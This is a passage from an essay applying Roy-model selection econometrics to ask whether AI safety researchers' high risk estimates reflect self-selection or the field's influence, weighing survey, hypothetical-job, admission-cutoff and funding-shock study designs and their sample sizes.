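Outside pay could serve the same purpose as the rabbit price, but no plausible fall in it would bring nearly every machine-learning researcher into a field that takes 1% of them. The full spread of talent for safety work therefore can't be observed. Smaller changes in outside pay can still help estimate how that talent varies with, say, education, by comparing people who had the same chance of entering, because selection distorts both sides of the comparison equally.

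Honore and Heckman showed that data from several markets with different prices can also identify the model. For AI researchers, the markets might be cities or years. Isolating the effect of entering the field on beliefs requires something that changes entry without changing beliefs directly, which is harder to find. Some studies of schooling use the distance to a college. The equivalent here would be the distance to the nearest safety organisation, but people who live near one probably also hear more about AI risk.

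### Ranges instead of single answers

Mourifié, Henry and Méango (2017), in *Sharp Bounds for the Roy Model*, instead calculated the range of answers that fit the data. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 students enter AI safety and 8 of them find permanent jobs, while 592 of the other 990 find permanent jobs elsewhere. The simplest version of the model assumes that a student who could succeed in only one occupation chooses that one, so the 400 who failed would have failed in either. The 8 could succeed in safety, and so might any of the 592, so the share of students who could succeed there is between 0.8% and 60%, a range too wide to be much use.

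Ranges can also refute the simple model. Suppose 30% of a safety course's graduates one year enter the field and succeed, so at least 30% had the ability. The next year, hiring elsewhere collapses while conditions in the safety field stay the same, and only 25% of an equally able class succeed in any occupation. Under the simple model, at most 25% could then have succeeded in safety. The two ranges contradict each other, so something besides the chance of success must have affected people's choices. Mourifié and colleagues show that the simple model can fail in this way only if the data include something that affects success in just one occupation. If only 1% of people entered the field, the lower limit could never exceed 1%, so the test would need a narrower population, such as the course's graduates.

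### Choices among several occupations

Two papers from November 2026 deal with people who have more than two options. Kim gives conditions for correcting the selection bias in each occupation. With four options, such as building more capable models, company safety work, non-profit safety work and leaving AI, the bias generally depends on three probabilities. Separating it from the effects of people's characteristics can then require four continuous characteristics, such as age or test scores. One such characteristic may be enough if people's tastes for the different jobs follow a particular distribution and only their taste for the chosen job is related to how well they do in it.

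Kim applied the method to pay gaps between male and female Korean graduates. The correction substantially narrowed the gap in large firms but hardly changed the results for scientific and other jobs, or for public and private employers. How much sorting matters evidently depends on which jobs one compares.

*Roy Models in Centralized Assignment Mechanisms* (Bertanha, Henry and colleagues, 2026) studies university admissions in which students rank courses and a central system assigns places by exam score. Comparing students just above and below a cutoff gives little information about students far from it, so the paper also uses the rankings. If a student ranks engineering above law because of the pay, any estimate that the student would earn more in law must be wrong.

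Fellowships could ask applicants to rank research groups and outside jobs in the same way. But people apply to safety fellowships for reasons other than pay, so their rankings would show which job they valued most overall, not where they would earn most. The method also ignores how students affect one another, and in the safety field, worried colleagues may be an important influence on beliefs.

### A survey before people choose

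The most direct study would measure all four traits in students and early-career machine-learning researchers, then record who entered the safety field over the next five years. It would measure the average shift before the field could influence people. It would also give the correlations between traits in the reference population, and regressing entry on the traits would estimate each trait's weight.

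The survey could ask about jobs that people don't expect to take, which would fill part of the gap in the data. In *Ex Ante Returns and Occupational Choice* (2017), Arcidiacono, Hotz and colleagues asked male undergraduates at Duke University what they would earn in various occupations and how likely they were to choose each. The version published in 2020 reports that the answers were highly informative about the students' later occupations and earnings. Students tended to choose occupations in which they expected to gain, and factors other than pay also mattered.

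The main weakness is that so few people enter the field. A survey with 2,778 respondents, as many as the 2023 survey of AI authors had, would include only about 28 future entrants if 1% entered. Even ten would reveal a shift as large as the 1.33 standard deviations in the example with four equal, unrelated traits. Correlations among entrants take many more. To detect a correlation r with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, a study needs about

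n = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

| Predicted correlation inside the field | Safety researchers needed |
|---|---|
| −0.29, between any two of four equal, unrelated traits | about 90 |
| 0.15, between pay given up and the risk estimate if belief doesn't affect entry | about 350 |
| 0.05, between the risk estimate and long-term concern if their correlation outside is 0.4 | over 3,000 |

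To end up with 90 entrants, a study would need to start with 9,000 people. Surveying people already in the field is much cheaper, but their beliefs may have changed since they joined. A study of 59 people, the number who shared their answers at the Summit on Existential Security, would detect a correlation of −0.29 only about 60% of the time.

Stated probabilities reduce the problem, because students who give a 5% and a 20% chance of entering both provide information about the weights, even if neither enters.

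### Hypothetical job offers

A second study would show machine-learning researchers pairs of invented jobs and ask which they would take. The jobs would differ at random in salary, mission (safety research or a commercial product) and employer (a company, a non-profit or a government). In real life, well-paid jobs are often more interesting or prestigious too, and randomizing the salary would remove that link.

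The answers would show how much pay people would give up for safety work, and whether that amount rises with their risk estimate. Under the product rule, if people who put the risk at 5% would give up $20,000 a year, otherwise similar people who put it at 10% would give up $40,000. If both groups would give up $20,000, the weight on the risk estimate is zero.

Heckman's notes also give a way to compare weights without assuming that people's other motives follow a normal curve. If a small rise in one trait increases the chance of choosing the safety job by 4 percentage points, and an equal rise in another increases it by 2, the first trait has twice the weight. The unknown distribution of the other motives scales both figures equally, so it cancels out of their ratio, as long as those motives are unrelated to the two traits.

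They may well be related to beliefs, because the experiment randomises jobs, not people's views. One solution is to give randomly chosen respondents new information. Mendola and Minale (2018) did this with university students in Mozambique, who overestimated what graduates earned in the public and private sectors and underestimated what they earned from self-employment. The students revised their beliefs and the occupations they said they would choose. A similar study of AI risk would need stronger material than the short passages in Field's survey, which barely changed people's concern.

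A study needs about 3,100 choices, or ten from each of 310 people, to detect that safety work raises the share of people who choose a job from 50% to 55%. In practice it needs somewhat more, because one person's choices resemble each other. It needs about four times as many to show that the effect of safety work is five percentage points larger among the more worried half of respondents than among the less worried half.

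The main weakness is that the choices are hypothetical. Turning down $300,000 is easier when the offer isn't real, and people may also want to look altruistic. Both would make the estimated weight on pay too low.

### Accepted and narrowly rejected applicants

A third study would separate selection from what happens after people join by comparing applicants who barely win a place in a training programme with those who barely miss one. The two groups should be similar at the start, so a later difference in their beliefs probably comes from the programme.

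Teach For America, which places graduates as teachers in poor areas of the United States for two years, has provided the data for several such studies. From 2007 it scored applicants and set a threshold for admission. *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?* (Mo and Conn, 2018) surveyed over 32,000 applicants and compared those on either side of the threshold. Taking part made people more likely to consider American society unfair and to blame poverty on the system instead of the poor. *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2015) used a similar comparison and found that taking part also made people more likely to work in education. *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs About Education* (Conn, Lovison and Mo, 2022) used the design to study views on school reform, because critics worried that the programme's alumni shared a particular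 outlook, a worry people also raise about AI safety.

In AI safety, a study would ask programme applicants for their risk estimates before the admission decision and again a year or two later. Suppose applicants initially average 16%, compared with 5% in the reference population, and later the accepted applicants average 22% and the narrowly rejected ones 17%. The 11-point gap between applicants and the reference population existed before the programme began, and the programme accounts for the later 5-point gap between accepted and narrowly rejected applicants.

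Nobody seems to have done this. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, examined 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants, though all scored applicants and kept their contact details. MATS has surveyed its alumni but warns that the 123 people who answered were disproportionately engaged and successful. According to Thomas-Walters, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. These alumni might well have entered the field anyway.

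The main weakness is the small sample size. In the summer 2026 round, MATS made 126 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. Comparing these groups would reliably detect only a difference of at least 0.43 standard deviations, or 0.65 in log-odds at the baseline spread. The evening event at Harvard raised its audience's average by 0.26 in log-odds. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 520 people in each group, more than eight times as many as were on the waiting list. Accounting for each person's earlier answer might halve this number, but several programmes would still have to pool their data.

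MATS also has an earlier cutoff with many more applicants on either side, but it would not help. Applicants who barely pass it almost never make a research group's final list, so they mostly end up in the same position as those who barely fail.

The comparison group has other faults. Some rejected applicants try again, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants had applied before. Others join the field by another route, which makes the two groups more alike and leads the comparison to understate the field's influence. MATS also looks for people already committed to reducing AI risk, who may have less room to change their minds. Mid-career programmes could broaden the sample. Jacob's *Lateral Workshop applications* reports that a three-day workshop for experienced professionals received over 700 applications and turned away some top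 candidates for lack of space.

A lottery among borderline applicants would give a cleaner comparison. A MATS staff member objected that mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with, and that a weaker group of fellows would be a significant loss when little time may remain before human-level AI. Thomas-Walters replied that studying past applicants avoids both problems. This works for tracking careers, which are often public, but past applicants' earlier risk estimates are lost unless the programme recorded them.

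### Sudden changes in money

A fourth study would compare the people who enter the field before and after a jump in outside pay or a fall in safety funding. It would record how many entered in each period and their risk estimates, preferably from their applications.

With four equal, unrelated traits, if a general rise in outside pay cut the share entering from 5% to 1%, the average risk estimate among new entrants should rise from 20% to 28%. Detecting this rise would take about 135 entrants in each period. If the extra money goes mainly to stars, however, the spread of outside pay also widens, which lowers the average estimate in the field. The study would therefore need data on the whole distribution of salaries, not only the average.

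The model is hard to estimate from changes in pay, mainly because the events that change pay often change beliefs too. A breakthrough in AI raises both researchers' salaries and their worries. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 looks more promising, because it cut off a source of funding for AI safety for reasons unrelated to AI. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, so comparing entrants before and after would measure the combined effect of both events.

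Comparing cities could help separate the effect of outside pay from the effect of news about AI. If a company opens a large laboratory in one city, outside pay rises more there than elsewhere, while the news reaches researchers everywhere. But the laboratory's staff may also influence what local researchers think about the risk, and few cities have enough new safety researchers for a precise comparison.

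### Findings that would refute the account

The clearest evidence against selection on belief would be that future entrants were no more worried than people who stayed out but had the same skill, long-term concern and outside pay. The risk estimate would then have no direct weight in the decision to enter, though belief could still be linked to entry through long-term concern. If entrants as a whole were also no more worried than the reference population, selection could not explain any of the field's high average risk estimate.

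A study would need to be large enough to tell a small difference from none. With 100 entrants and a much larger comparison group, the margin of error is about 0.2 standard deviations. If the two groups had the same average in the sample and the reference population's average were 5%, the true average among entrants would probably be between 3.8% and 6.6%, assuming the baseline spread. Selection that weak could explain little of a gap between 5% and 25%.

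The other studies could also produce evidence against the model. People with higher risk estimates might not be willing to give up more pay for a safety job. Applicants to training programmes might start out no more worried than other researchers, and only those accepted might become worried later. In that case, the field's influence on its members would be a better explanation than self-selection.

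Some failed predictions would count only against the version of the model that assumes normal distributions. For example, if opinions varied more inside the field than outside it, the formula for the spread of opinions would be wrong, but people could still be sorting themselves by belief.

A defender of the model could explain away almost any of these results by pointing to the unobserved term u or choosing a different distribution of traits. Honoré and Heckman proved that the general model has no empirical content without further restrictions. To test it properly, researchers would have to publish their restrictions before collecting the data, including which traits they will measure, the expected direction of each trait's effect, and how small a difference they will treat as zero.
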